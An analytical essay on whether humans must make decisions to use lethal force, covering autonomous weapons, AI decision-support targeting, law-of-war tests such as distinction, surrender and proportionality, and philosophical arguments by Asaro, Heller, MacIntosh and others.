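# Human judgement and machine decision-making in the use of lethal force

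## The argument and its background

Armed forces now use software to find and rank targets, and some of their weapons can attack without a person's approval. Many people hold that a human must still make the decision to kill. They argue that only a human can grasp what the act means, foresee its consequences and judge whether it is legal and moral. Engineers, philosophers, lawyers and soldiers have debated this claim since the early 2000s, focusing first on robots and more recently on software that advises the people who order attacks.

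Suppose a targeting system has compared a man's phone records and daily movements with those of suspected fighters, found a close match and marked him as a target. The operator who reviews the target sees his location on a screen, along with a recommended bomb and an estimate of the number of civilians in nearby houses. The operator can approve or refuse the attack, but knows about the man only what the screen shows.

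The case is invented, though most of its parts have counterparts in use or on sale. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes software that nominates people whose pattern of life correlates with that of other suspects. It also cites a reported Israeli system that alerts its operators when a chosen person's phone reaches a given place, and a chatbot that an American company advertised for choosing munitions. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports, citing sources, that AI tools including Anthropic's Claude sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets for American commanders during the Iran war of 2026.

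### Who does what in an attack

The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain or, more formally, the targeting cycle. In the proposed strike, finding means picking the man out of the data, fixing means establishing where he is, and tracking means following him as he moves. Targeting means deciding to attack him and choosing the weapon. Engaging means releasing the bomb, and assessing means checking what it did.

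Machines can carry out many of the steps in using lethal force without raising the question of who decides. A drone, for example, may take off, navigate and film by itself while a pilot far away chooses every target. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Asaro (2012) calls a system an autonomous weapon when it carries out the targeting or the engaging independently of direct human control. The usual definition is similar and covers weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Such a weapon need not contain any AI, and some writers include landmines.

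A decision support system gathers and analyses data and advises people on targets or attacks, but it does not release a weapon. It may describe a situation, predict what an enemy will do or recommend a course of action. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons in the phase where forces carry out a mission, whereas decision support can be used much earlier, when staff draw up the list of targets, and afterwards, when they assess the damage. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, but the same mistake by a decision support system leads to an attack only if somebody believes it and acts on it.

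The same equipment can fall on either side of this line. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages a target the system has detected and selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. The two modes differ in a setting and in the orders that govern it.

People in the field describe the human's role with three phrases. A human *in the loop* must act before the weapon fires. A human *on the loop* watches and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, the attack proceeds without human action or supervision. These phrases are coarse, and "in the loop" covers different arrangements that a five-step scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey separates. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) adapts this scale slightly.

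| What the program does | What the human does | Usual phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no selection | Selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
| Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | In the loop |
| Selects the target | Must approve before the attack | In the loop |
| Selects and attacks | Supervises and can abort | On the loop |
| Selects and attacks within set mission goals | Sets the goals and activates the weapon | Out of the loop |

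The operator in the proposed strike is in the loop, but only to approve or refuse. An operator given one candidate and a recommendation can decide without comparing anything, whereas choosing among several candidates requires at least comparing them.

### The premises

Put as a sequence of steps, the argument for a human decision runs as follows.

1. Every use of lethal force needs its own justification. That a war is lawful, or that an enemy is dangerous, does not settle whether this person may be killed now.
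2. To justify a use of force, someone must reason about what the act means, what its consequences will be and what grounds it has in law and morality.
3. Humans can reason in this way. Machines cannot, or, if they can, they may not do it in a human's place.
4. So a human must decide on every use of lethal force.

The first premise depends on what counts as one use of force. Asaro wants a human determination of legitimacy "in each and every case". But a commander who releases a munition to search an area for enemy radars has decided to attack radars in general, and the munition attacks whichever one it detects. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the UN Human Rights Council, allowed that such a commander remains in a "wider loop", setting the goals and deciding whether to activate the weapon. The word "case" could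 mean either an attack or a particular target. The commander may have satisfied the premise at launch under the first meaning, but not under the second. Much of the disagreement over autonomous weapons is about which meaning to adopt.

Under the second premise, the operator would have to identify the target correctly, appreciate that approval ends this man's life, and think about who is in the houses and what his death will lead to. The legal part includes distinction, the rule that attacks may be directed only at fighters and military objectives, and proportionality, the rule against civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

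There is a gap between the third premise and the conclusion. The premises show that a human must *reason* about the killing, but the conclusion is only that a human must *decide* on it. Someone with the power to decide might not reason at all, yet would still satisfy a rule that required only a human decision. To follow from the premises, the conclusion must be the stronger claim that a human has to decide based on their own reasoning about the case.

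### Two versions of the third premise

Asaro separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make these decisions and perform acceptably from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. The capability version of the argument is the empirical claim that machines judge worse than people do. The authority version is the moral claim that machines should not make the decision, however well they perform.

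Heyns gave a fair summary of the capability version of the argument. War often calls for common sense, a view of the larger picture, an understanding of people's intentions and some anticipation of events, and he thought robots poor at all of these. Decisions over life and death may also call for compassion. Human Rights Watch had stressed compassion in *The Case Against Killer Robots* (2012), arguing that a person who identifies with another human being will be more reluctant to harm them.

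Heyns also set out the case for autonomous weapons. Robots do not act from revenge or panic, and they do not rape. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to survive, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if fired upon. Defenders of the technology insisted that it should be compared with what human soldiers actually do, and Heyns conceded that this is "not always a very high standard". He thought a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might meet the legal requirements, but that it might not if it had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

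A difficult example for the capability version comes from within the movement against these weapons. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* is a personal essay published, but not endorsed, by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who campaign on the issue. It describes an imagined missile that examines its target in the last moments of flight, too late for a remote pilot to react, and aborts if it detects people nearby. Such a missile would probably spare civilians whom an ordinary missile would kill, but a machine would in effect be deciding whether to kill. The essay concludes that worries about accuracy support regulation and slow deployment, and that a categorical ban needs some other principle. That seems right. The capability version can support strict limits, but they have to loosen as machines improve, and the technology of 2012 and 2013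 is a poor guide to what machines can do now.

The authority version does not depend on the state of the technology. Heyns wrote that even if autonomous weapons could comply with the law and would save lives on average, one would still have to ask whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, and if it is, no level of technical competence could justify using them. The protection extends to enemy fighters as well as civilians. Anyone who accepts this version must be willing to forgo a machine that would have killed fewer innocent people.

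The argument's weak point is its foundation. Even people who believe that a machine should never decide to kill disagree about why. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who opposed a ban, objected that the argument stops at a moral principle "that one either accepts or does not". Asaro replied that the principle is already implicit in the law of war and in due process. The ICRAC essayist instead wrote that campaigners had declared a new principle because the threat was new, and that nobody had proved it from existing law or philosophy.

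Writers often mix the two versions, which is easy to do when appealing to compassion. If compassion matters because it prevents wrongful killings, a machine that prevented more of them without feeling anything would meet the objection. But the objection would stand, whatever the machine's record, if being killed by something that cannot feel compassion is itself a wrong.

### From a founding statement to the United Nations

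The early debate was largely between roboticists. Ronald Arkin presented his vision of ethically restrained weapons at a 2004 symposium in Sanremo, and argued that robots, free of fear and anger, might obey the laws of war better than soldiers. He later proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any action the law prohibits. Sharkey replied that no foreseeable technology supported this hope. He also warned that autonomous weapons would interact unpredictably and speed up war beyond human control.

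In September 2009 Sharkey, Asaro, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield. ICRAC's short *Mission Statement* (2009) calls for a discussion of arms control. Its best-known sentence, that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people", appears in a list of matters to consider, alongside robot space weapons and the arming of unmanned systems with nuclear weapons. A year later, participants at a workshop in Berlin went further. By majority vote, they called it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force and required that at least one human being be personally responsible for any such decision. They also complained that the increasing pace of war was undermining the capacity of humans still in the loop to decide responsibly.

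The debate widened in 2012. Anderson and Waxman argued in the spring that autonomous weapons would arrive gradually and inevitably, that some would bring humanitarian benefits, and that a prohibition was therefore unworkable and ethically questionable. Asaro replied that summer with an article proposing a treaty. Human Rights Watch published its case for a ban on 19 November. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force". The phrase does not specify what level is appropriate. Non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in the same year. In Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams gives the authority version of the argument,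 objecting that such machines cross "a fundamental moral line".

Heyns's report of April 2013 brought these arguments before governments. It covered compliance with the law, responsibility for wrongful deaths, the danger that states would go to war more easily, and the principled objection to machines that decide to kill. Heyns asked states to adopt national moratoria, not an immediate ban, while an international panel worked out a policy. On 30 May 2013 states discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum for the first time, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Talks under a UN weapons convention began the next year, and Anews reported that the parties agreed in November 2026 to continue them for two more years.

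### Deciding and ratifying

Asaro argued that even if a system could tell civilians from fighters better than a person can, an army could use it to advise the person, who would keep the authority to attack. This looks like a good compromise because it combines the machine's accuracy with human judgement. The proposed strike follows this arrangement, and American officials invoke it too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

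The compromise works only if the person who receives the advice keeps exercising their own judgement. Asaro recognised this himself, writing that a human in the process is necessary but not sufficient, because it would be easy to seat a poorly trained person before a stream of designated targets and have them press a button for each. Without time to deliberate or enough information, that person "may be no better than an automaton". Heyns made a similar point about supervisors who can override a weapon. The machine may act within nanoseconds, on information the supervisor cannot practically access, in which case the human is effectively out of the loop. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a human using decision support can become a "passive approver" of recommendations.

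Speed is only part of the issue. A guided missile carries out a choice that someone has already made. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* observes that targeting software changes how people make the choice. By the time the operator in the proposed strike looks at the screen, the system has picked this man out of thousands, selected the facts that describe him and made a recommendation. The operator may have more information than a soldier with a rifle but still have no independent view of the man.

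The pressure is towards giving AI a larger role in targeting. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that foresees replacing the current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

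An operator who has weighed the case and one who has merely gone along with the recommendation may both approve it, and if the recommendation is good, the result will be the same. They differ in whether they would have refused if the target had been a civilian, which nobody can tell from a single approval.

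## What must be judged before an attack is justified

The operator and the commander need standards for deciding whether to approve the proposed strike. The first set comes from the law of war, whose main rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, not to be confused with the campaign group ICRAC), which promotes the law of war, regards the central rules as customary law, binding on every state.

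A commander has to judge, roughly in this order, whether the target is lawful, whether the person has surrendered or otherwise dropped out of the fight, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and which precautions are feasible. Better information can settle part of each question, but somebody still has to interpret words such as "direct", "clearly", "excessive" and "feasible" for the case at hand.

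### Lawful targets

Article 48 lays down the rule of distinction, and Article 52 defines which objects are military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship meets the definition by its nature, but a house meets it only because of what people are doing there, so its status can change within an hour.

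Members of the armed forces are combatants, apart from medics and chaplains. Nearly everyone else is a civilian, and Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Whether someone wears a uniform or stands beside a rocket launcher is a question of fact, but how much uncertainty a commander may tolerate is a matter of judgement. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but the article sets no percentage at which doubt begins. According to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the test is whether the indications in the particular situation are sufficient to warrant an attack. If a targeting system reported a 90 per cent match, someone would still have to decide whether the other 10 per cent was doubt in the legal sense.

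If the man in the proposed strike wears no uniform, he could still be a lawful target. The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* distinguishes two ways this can happen. If he belongs to an organised armed group and his lasting role is to fight, the opposing side may attack him at any time, even at home, until he gives up that role. Otherwise he is a civilian, and they may attack him only while he is engaged in a specific hostile act. Someone who handles the group's money or politics stays a civilian. This matters for a system that works from phone records, because a group's bookkeeper may ring the same numbers and visit the same houses as its fighters. A close match is evidence that the man associates with fighters, but it takes a further inference to conclude that he is one.

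### Civilians who take part

No treaty defines taking a "direct part" in hostilities. The ICRC published guidance on the phrase in 2009, after workshops with about forty experts, as the legal scholar Michael Schmitt recounts in a critique of the guidance. The text expresses only the ICRC's views, as JNSLP's *ICRC releases its Direct Participation in Hostilities study* (2009) noted, so it does not bind states. Under the guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets all three of its tests.

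The first requirement is the threshold of harm, which an act meets if it is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity or, failing that, to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects from attack. The harm need not actually occur. Clearing the enemy's mines meets the threshold, and so does tapping the phones of its high command. Refusing to act as an informer does not, because failing to help an army is different from harming it.

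Direct causation requires that an act cause the harm in one causal step, or that it be an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that does. This excludes much of the work that armies need in order to fight. Workers in an ammunition factory, for example, only build up the capacity to shoot. One of several lookouts at an ambush does take a direct part in hostilities, even if the ambush could go ahead without that person.

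The third test, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be specifically designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Robbing a bank in wartime and stealing army equipment for private use both fail this test. Refugees who block a road and hold up a column may do real military damage, but they also fail because they are not doing it for the other side. Blocking the same road to cover a rebel retreat would meet the test.

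Whether a civilian driving a truck of ammunition meets all three tests depends on where the load is going. A driver delivering to an active firing position at the front meets them all, because the load will add to the harm within the hour, the delivery is part of the fighting, and its purpose is to help one side against the other. The driver may become a target on the way there and remains one until the return trip is over. If the same driver takes the load from the factory to a port, to be shipped to a distant depot, the ammunition still adds to an army's capacity and is still meant for use against its enemy. But the drive fails the test of direct causation, because several further steps separate it from any shot. The truck is a military objective on both journeys, but an attacker must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm only on the journey to the port.

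The two trucks may look identical from the air. Their cargo, route and destination are matters of fact, though some of these facts lie in the future. Deciding whether the delivery is "an integral part" of an operation requires interpretation, and distance does not settle it. The ICRC counts loading bombs onto an aircraft for a raid the next day as direct participation, even if the target is far away and the crew will choose it only in flight. It also holds that a driver who does not know that the truck contains a remote-controlled bomb keeps civilian protection.

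A civilian's protection from attack returns when their hostile act ends, and lapses again if they commit another. Lawyers call this the revolving door. Armies dislike it, but the ICRC defends it, arguing that even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. If that is right, a system that scores people on past behaviour does not establish whether they are taking part in hostilities now, which is the legal test.

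### Surrender and incapacity

A lawful target can stop being one in seconds. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. That covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, in each case provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The rule protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight, so an attacker who did not look properly cannot plead ignorance.

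The facts that indicate surrender are postures, gestures and the position of weapons. The ICRC's commentary on the article, which Heller quotes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), lists the usual signs. Soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, or cease fire and come out under a white flag. Aircrews waggle the aircraft's wings and, if they can, open the cockpit. Ships lower their flags.

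Judging whether an enemy is surrendering requires interpreting signs. According to the ICRC, there is no single legally agreed way to surrender, and states disagree even about the white flag. Belgium and France are among those that take it to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take it to mean a wish to negotiate. The behaviour of wounded soldiers is even harder to interpret. They may lie unconscious, wave incoherently from pain, or crawl towards the enemy's line because the nearest doctor is there.

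The man in the proposed strike has no reason to surrender, since he does not know anyone is watching him. But he might be badly wounded in the house, and a phone's location would not show that.

### Excessive harm

Even if the target is lawful, the commander must weigh the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage. Article 51 states this rule of proportionality in terms of civilian harm that "may be expected" and a "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", and Article 57 applies the same standard to those who plan or decide on an attack. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so an attack is judged by what the commander could expect beforehand, even if it turns out badly or a reckless attack happens to hit empty houses.

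Heller divides the test into three assessments: the civilian harm, the military advantage, and whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. The estimate of harm is the most factual, since it depends on who is in a targeted building and what a bomb would do to it, and armed forces have established methods for estimating this. The advantage depends partly on facts and partly on the plan for the campaign, while no one can measure whether the harm is excessive.

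An invented case shows how far agreement on the facts can go without producing agreement on the verdict. Two commanders, Hill and Brandt, are defending the same town. The enemy has put a command post next to a block of flats. Both commanders accept a forecast with a 50 per cent chance that an attack on the post would kill no civilians, a 30 per cent chance that it would kill four, and a 20 per cent chance that it would kill fourteen. The expected number of deaths is therefore

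0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 14 = 4.

They also agree that destroying the post would delay the enemy's assault by twelve hours.

Hill thinks the town must hold, because losing it would open the road to a much larger city. Hill would therefore accept at most one civilian death for every two hours gained, or six for the twelve hours, and finds the attack proportionate at four deaths. Brandt thinks the army could give up the town and retake it later, and would accept at most one death for every four hours, or three in all. Brandt must therefore call the attack off.

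If *D* is the expected number of deaths, *T* the hours gained and *r* the number of deaths a commander would accept per hour, the attack passes if *D* ≤ *rT*. With *D* = 4 and *T* = 12, *r* must be at least one third, so the attack passes at Hill's rate of a half but not at Brandt's rate of a quarter. No real commander has such a rate in mind, and there is no reason why it should stay the same from one attack to the next. But anyone who reaches a verdict in this case has in effect decided whether *r* is at least one third, and the Protocol contains no value for *r*.

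Both verdicts are defensible, because a competent officer could hold either view of the campaign. But lawyers often appeal to what a reasonable military commander would decide, and by that standard an officer who accepted six hundred deaths for the same half day would have no defence. Using the agreed figure of four deaths is also a choice, because the likeliest single outcome is that nobody dies, and there is a one in five chance of fourteen deaths. The treaty does not specify whether harm that "may be expected" means the average, the likeliest result or any serious risk.

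The law does not fix a rate of acceptable civilian harm for each type of target, partly because a target's value changes with the situation. A tank that commands a river crossing in the morning may have little military value by evening if the battle has moved on. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, therefore requires anyone using an autonomous weapon to keep it constantly updated on the military advantage. For the same reason, the legal scholar Jarna Petman, whom Heller cites, rejects any tariff of one civilian per combatant, two per unit commander and three per tank. Another difficulty is that the harm and the advantage being compared are often different in kind. Jeroen van den Boogaard gives the example of weighing the loss of vital civilian infrastructure against the destruction of one tank with four soldiers in it.

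Elliot Winter proposes using lives as a common unit and comparing the number an attack would take with the number it would save. This works for an attack on a launcher that is about to fire on a village, but it works badly when the attack gains a twelve-hour delay, whose value depends on what the army does with the time. Heller, who is otherwise friendly to machines, doubts that such quantification is always possible and calls it inherently value-laden. Asaro argues that the values do not exist before the judgement, because people partly set them while making it. Publishing a rate could also lead commanders to treat it as an allowance and regard any attack below the limit as approved. Software can put figures on both sides of the comparison, but somebody still has to choose *r*.

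None of this shows that people apply the test well. Heller reports that many military lawyers doubt whether soldiers can apply it, and that civilians may walk into the target area during the fifteen minutes a cruise missile can spend in flight. He also points out that some cases need little weighing, because an attack on a submarine at sea endangers few or no civilians, and only massive civilian harm would be excessive for a target as valuable as Osama bin Laden. These examples are fair, but they are at the easy ends of the scale, while Hill and Brandt are in the middle.

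### Feasible precautions

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

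These duties apply even to an attack that would pass the proportionality test. If four deaths would be acceptable but waiting until evening would reduce that to one without losing any military advantage, the commander has to wait. In the proposed strike, the commander should ask whether a smaller bomb would do, whether the man will soon leave the house, and whether a second source can confirm who he is. The commander still has a duty to choose the bomb with care, even though the system has recommended one.

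People can agree on what sensors, munitions and time are available and still disagree about which precautions are "feasible", because an army can take almost any precaution if it accepts more delay or more danger to its own troops. What is feasible also changes with technology. In a 2011 speech quoted by Asaro, Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, observed that weapons operated from a safe distance often allow time to choose the target and the moment of attack carefully, which makes greater precautions feasible. Heller goes further and reads Article 57 as obliging a state to use an autonomous weapon in place of soldiers if doing so would reduce civilian casualties.

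The duty to cancel an attack is harder to apply to autonomous weapons, because a problem must "become apparent" to someone, and after launch there may be nobody to notice it. Sassòli, who is hopeful about these weapons, concedes that lawyers would have to redefine which precautions count as feasible for them.

### How much understanding the tests need

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that nobody can apply these rules without understanding people. Sharkey writes that in a war against fighters without uniforms, knowing whom to kill depends on inferring other people's intentions and likely behaviour, and that humans understand one another in a way that machines cannot. Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello argue that a robot unable to tell fear from anger will have great trouble judging what someone means to do. Asaro argues more broadly that distinction is not a rule, however complex, for sorting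 each person into one of two categories. To apply the three-part test, someone must grasp the tactical importance of a possible harm, the causal structure of events, and the social and psychological setting that makes an act a military one. On his reading, the law requires combatants to deliberate about the loss of life and property their options would cause, and does not prescribe a calculation.

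Heller replies that the critics have misdescribed the law. Soldiers may attack an enemy in uniform whatever that enemy is thinking, and recognising a uniform requires identifying an object. A soldier who wants to surrender but gives no sign of it remains a lawful target. Firing at troops, marking targets and bringing ammunition to the front are also visible acts. Sassòli agrees that targeting decisions involve no subjective value judgement that would be beyond a machine. In a passage that Heller cites, he points out that even a human fighter never knows another's intent, need not inquire into it, and can respond only to objective signs of danger.

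The ICRC's guidance partly supports this reply. The experts at its workshops agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably establish a civilian's motives during operations, and that motives are therefore useless as a criterion for split-second decisions. Belligerent nexus concerns the purpose evident in the act's design, not the state of mind of the person who performs it.

Feigned surrender is a form of perfidy, which Article 37 prohibits. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects you, with the intent to betray that belief. A fighter commits it if he raises a white flag in order to shoot the soldiers who come to collect him. Robert Sparrow infers that a machine would have to tell real intentions from feigned ones. Heller answers that the law does not require this of anyone. Soldiers who see a clear sign of surrender must hold their fire even if they suspect a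 trick, until the other side does something hostile, such as reaching for a weapon. Heller is right about sincerity, and a robot's ability to hold its fire, which Heyns and Sassòli both count in its favour, would help here.

Heller is less convincing on the earlier step of recognising the sign. He describes surrender as a limited number of internationally recognised behaviours, but the commentary he relies on introduces its signs with "in general", and Article 41 extends to anyone whom the attacker ought to recognise "in the circumstances". The ICRC gives the example of two soldiers, one laying down a weapon to raise his hands and the other about to shoulder one. A sensor may record much the same movements from both. Telling them apart need not involve knowing what the soldiers are thinking, but it does involve knowing what happened in the preceding minute. Heller also argues that perfidy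 would have died out if humans could see through it. Its survival shows that people are fallible, but not that they are no better than machines at detecting it, and he admits that there is no obvious way to compare them.

Civilians who take part in hostilities are a harder test for Heller's argument. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller argues that if the guns are recognisably toys, the soldier or machine only has to recognise them, and the children's feelings do not matter. If the guns look real but the mother is shouting at the children to stop playing, the soldier or machine has to understand her words, and a machine may know the language when the soldier does not. If the guns look real and she shouts nothing so plain, Heller concedes that a human would be better at seeing that she fears a terrible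 mistake and that the children are playing. His view that machines lack this ability may become outdated as technology changes, but he and the critics agree that the law requires the ability in such a case.

The concession applies to more than the imagined family. Heller lists firing at the enemy among the acts that make a civilian a target regardless of intent. Under the ICRC's guidance, though, villagers who shoot at soldiers to stop them from looting, raping or murdering are not taking part in hostilities, because they are defending themselves and not helping the other side. An attacker can see the shooting but cannot tell from it alone why the villagers are shooting. The same is true when a civilian steals weapons from a base. In 2025 the ICRC wrote that the thief is a lawful target if the theft is meant to aid the enemy and a protected civilian if it is for personal gain, and it listed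 intent among the things an attacker must assess. This is in tension with its earlier insistence on objective purpose. The two can be reconciled if the attacker infers the purpose from circumstances, such as who is waiting for the weapons and where the last load went.

So Heller and Sassòli are right that the law does not require mind-reading, but an attacker must still interpret the outward signs. Heller concludes that intent is irrelevant in "most combat situations", but he offers no count, and the frequency must depend on the war. His claim is plausible for two uniformed armies in open country but doubtful for a campaign against people who live among civilians, which is where software that searches phone records is most useful. The man in the proposed strike displays no uniform, no raised hands and no hostile act, so everything that might make him a lawful target is an inference about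 his role.

### Lawful and still wrong

An attack can pass all four tests and still be one that nobody should carry out, because the tests establish only whether an attack is forbidden, not whether there is a reason to make it. A soldier asleep in a tent far behind the lines is a lawful target, as Heller notes, however little difference the soldier's death would make to the war. The ICRC treats ethical concerns as something to address in addition to the legal requirements.

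*The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) describes a commander with two options. One would bring a substantial military advantage but probably kill a significant number of civilians. The other would do less damage to the enemy but is unlikely to harm civilians. The commander may judge the first option proportionate and still hold back, because of harm that someone who knows the troops and shares their hardships can foresee. Article 51 permits this restraint but does not require it.

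Suppose, finally, that the man is a fighter, the neighbouring houses are empty and the bomb is the smallest available. The strike is then lawful, but if he is also the one person who could persuade his group to accept a ceasefire, killing him may prolong the war by months. Proportionality covers the civilian harm expected from the attack itself, and on most readings it would not cover deaths in battles that a ceasefire might have prevented. A commander who considered the consequences of the killing would still have to weigh those deaths.

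## Why the judgement is said to belong to a human

A machine might one day predict that killing the man in the proposed strike would ruin a ceasefire, and weigh that too. On the authority version of the argument, it still should not make the decision. Anderson and Waxman complained that this version states a principle without justifying it, but its defenders have offered at least four reasons for it, which protect different people and count against different weapons. Human judgement may be part of what justice is. A state may owe the exercise of discretion to the people over whom it has power. Killing may be wrong unless the killer acts for the right reasons. Or war may need people who can decline to kill when the law would permit it.

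### Human judgement as part of justice

Asaro starts with how courts apply the law. Laws are always incomplete, so judges, lawyers, witnesses and juries have to work out how an abstract rule fits a concrete case. He defines due process as the right to have them do this in a publicly accountable way. It is essentially a right to question the rules and their application, and to appeal to informed human understanding. His argument can be reconstructed in four steps.

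1. Killing someone overrides the right to life, so an official who decides on it is making a determination about that person's human rights.
2. Such a determination is just only if it comes from a process in which someone can question the rule and whether it should apply here.
3. Human reason is constitutive of any such process. Without it there may be correct outcomes, but there is no justice.
4. So the official must be human, and no measure of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement.

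Asaro's argument depends mostly on the word "constitutive". If human judgement were only the best known means of reaching correct verdicts, a better means could replace it. Voting is constitutive of an election. Even a pollster who always predicted the winner could not replace the vote, because an election is supposed to be the voters' own choice. Asaro thinks human judgement has the same role in trials and in decisions to kill. He adds that military officers may delegate authority to subordinates, whom they must then supervise, because subordinates are also responsible agents. A machine is not a responsible agent, so nobody can delegate the authority to it.

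A battlefield, however, has almost none of the features of a court. The man targeted in the proposed strike does not know there is a case against him. He cannot challenge the phone records, call a witness or appeal, and he still could not if a human had studied his file for a week. If he is a fighter, the law of war does not entitle him to a hearing.

The political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the example of an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell at enemy positions. The shell kills soldiers because they are combatants who happen to be nearby, and nobody has weighed anything about them as individuals. Leveringhaus uses the case against the claim that machines violate their targets' dignity, but it counts equally against the claim that machines deny their targets due process. Few people think that the artillery operator denied anyone a fair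 procedure. If the operator did not, it is hard to see how a machine does when it picks one enemy soldier rather than another.

Asaro can still rely on his view that the law requires attackers to consider the lives they may take, which the officer who ordered the mortar fire could have done. But this is a duty on the attacker, not a right of the target to question anything. Once the argument no longer rests on the courtroom, it gives no reason to think that only human consideration counts.

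The analogy is stronger where an attack resembles a verdict. Suppose staff spend three weeks building a file on a named man before they add him to a target list. They have an allegation (that he is a fighter), evidence, and time. The commander could assign an officer to argue against the nomination, and investigators could reopen the file if the nomination turned out to be wrong. It makes sense here to require someone who can question the rule as well as apply it, but much less sense in a tank battle. Asaro wants his principle to hold in every use of force, but the courtroom analogy supports it best for lists of named people. Armies also now use a great deal of software for such lists.

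Some of his supporting claims are now dated. In 2012 he wrote that no known computational system could draw insight from contradictory perspectives, as a court must. Language models now routinely set out both sides of a legal dispute. He can drop the claim, since he says the constitutive point matters more, but he then has to defend that point without it.

### The rule of law as a reason to automate

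In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh draws the opposite conclusion from the same ideal of justice. He argues that the rule of law is meant to have people live under principles that officials apply impartially, for everyone's benefit. Human officials are biased, weak-willed and easily tired, and cannot work out everything their principles imply. Machines, in his view, could apply the law without these failings. Fallible people would have to write the programs, but they could do it at leisure rather than under fire, with colleagues checking the work and interest groups commenting on it.

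MacIntosh's military example is a civil war in which an outside state wants to arm one side but fears that its allies would also use the weapons to take revenge for old religious conflicts. He suggests that if the state instead sent autonomous weapons it had programmed itself, they could fight the war without taking revenge and give peace a better chance of lasting. He thinks that whether a human has enough control over such killing matters less than whether morality does.

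All this may seem to assume that law consists of clear rules, which MacIntosh calls the rote conception. He contrasts it with a deliberation conception, on which people argue over ambiguous rules whose application anyone can contest. Asaro plainly holds the deliberation conception, but MacIntosh thinks machines could do a good deal even then. He imagines a machine judge that picks one of the parties' proposed interpretations at random and searches past cases for premises that support it. If it finds none, it tries another. He argues that people who did not know how the machine reached the verdict might find it perfectly acceptable, because several verdicts are often defensible and the law is never more than "good enough".

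The example is less comfortable when applied to killing. In the case of Hill and Brandt, the two commanders defending a town, attacking the command post and leaving it alone were both defensible. A machine that tossed a coin to choose between these options would stay within the law, but four expected deaths would depend on the coin, and anyone who asked for the reason would get an argument composed afterwards. MacIntosh could fairly answer that the people in the flats already depend on whether Hill or Brandt happens to be on duty, which is no less arbitrary to them. But Hill has a reason for attacking, and a colleague who thinks it is a bad one can say so and perhaps change Hill's mind before the attack.

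Although MacIntosh's subtitle says that rule-of-law values "require" automation, he also concedes that a machine would have to be a moral agent to take a full part in law. Part of knowing what law is, he writes, is knowing that one should sometimes break it, so a machine that obeyed blindly would not fully understand it. The machine would need to make choices because they are arguably right, justify them when challenged, learn from other agents when it is mistaken, and have ends of its own. He concludes that such an agent "must care".

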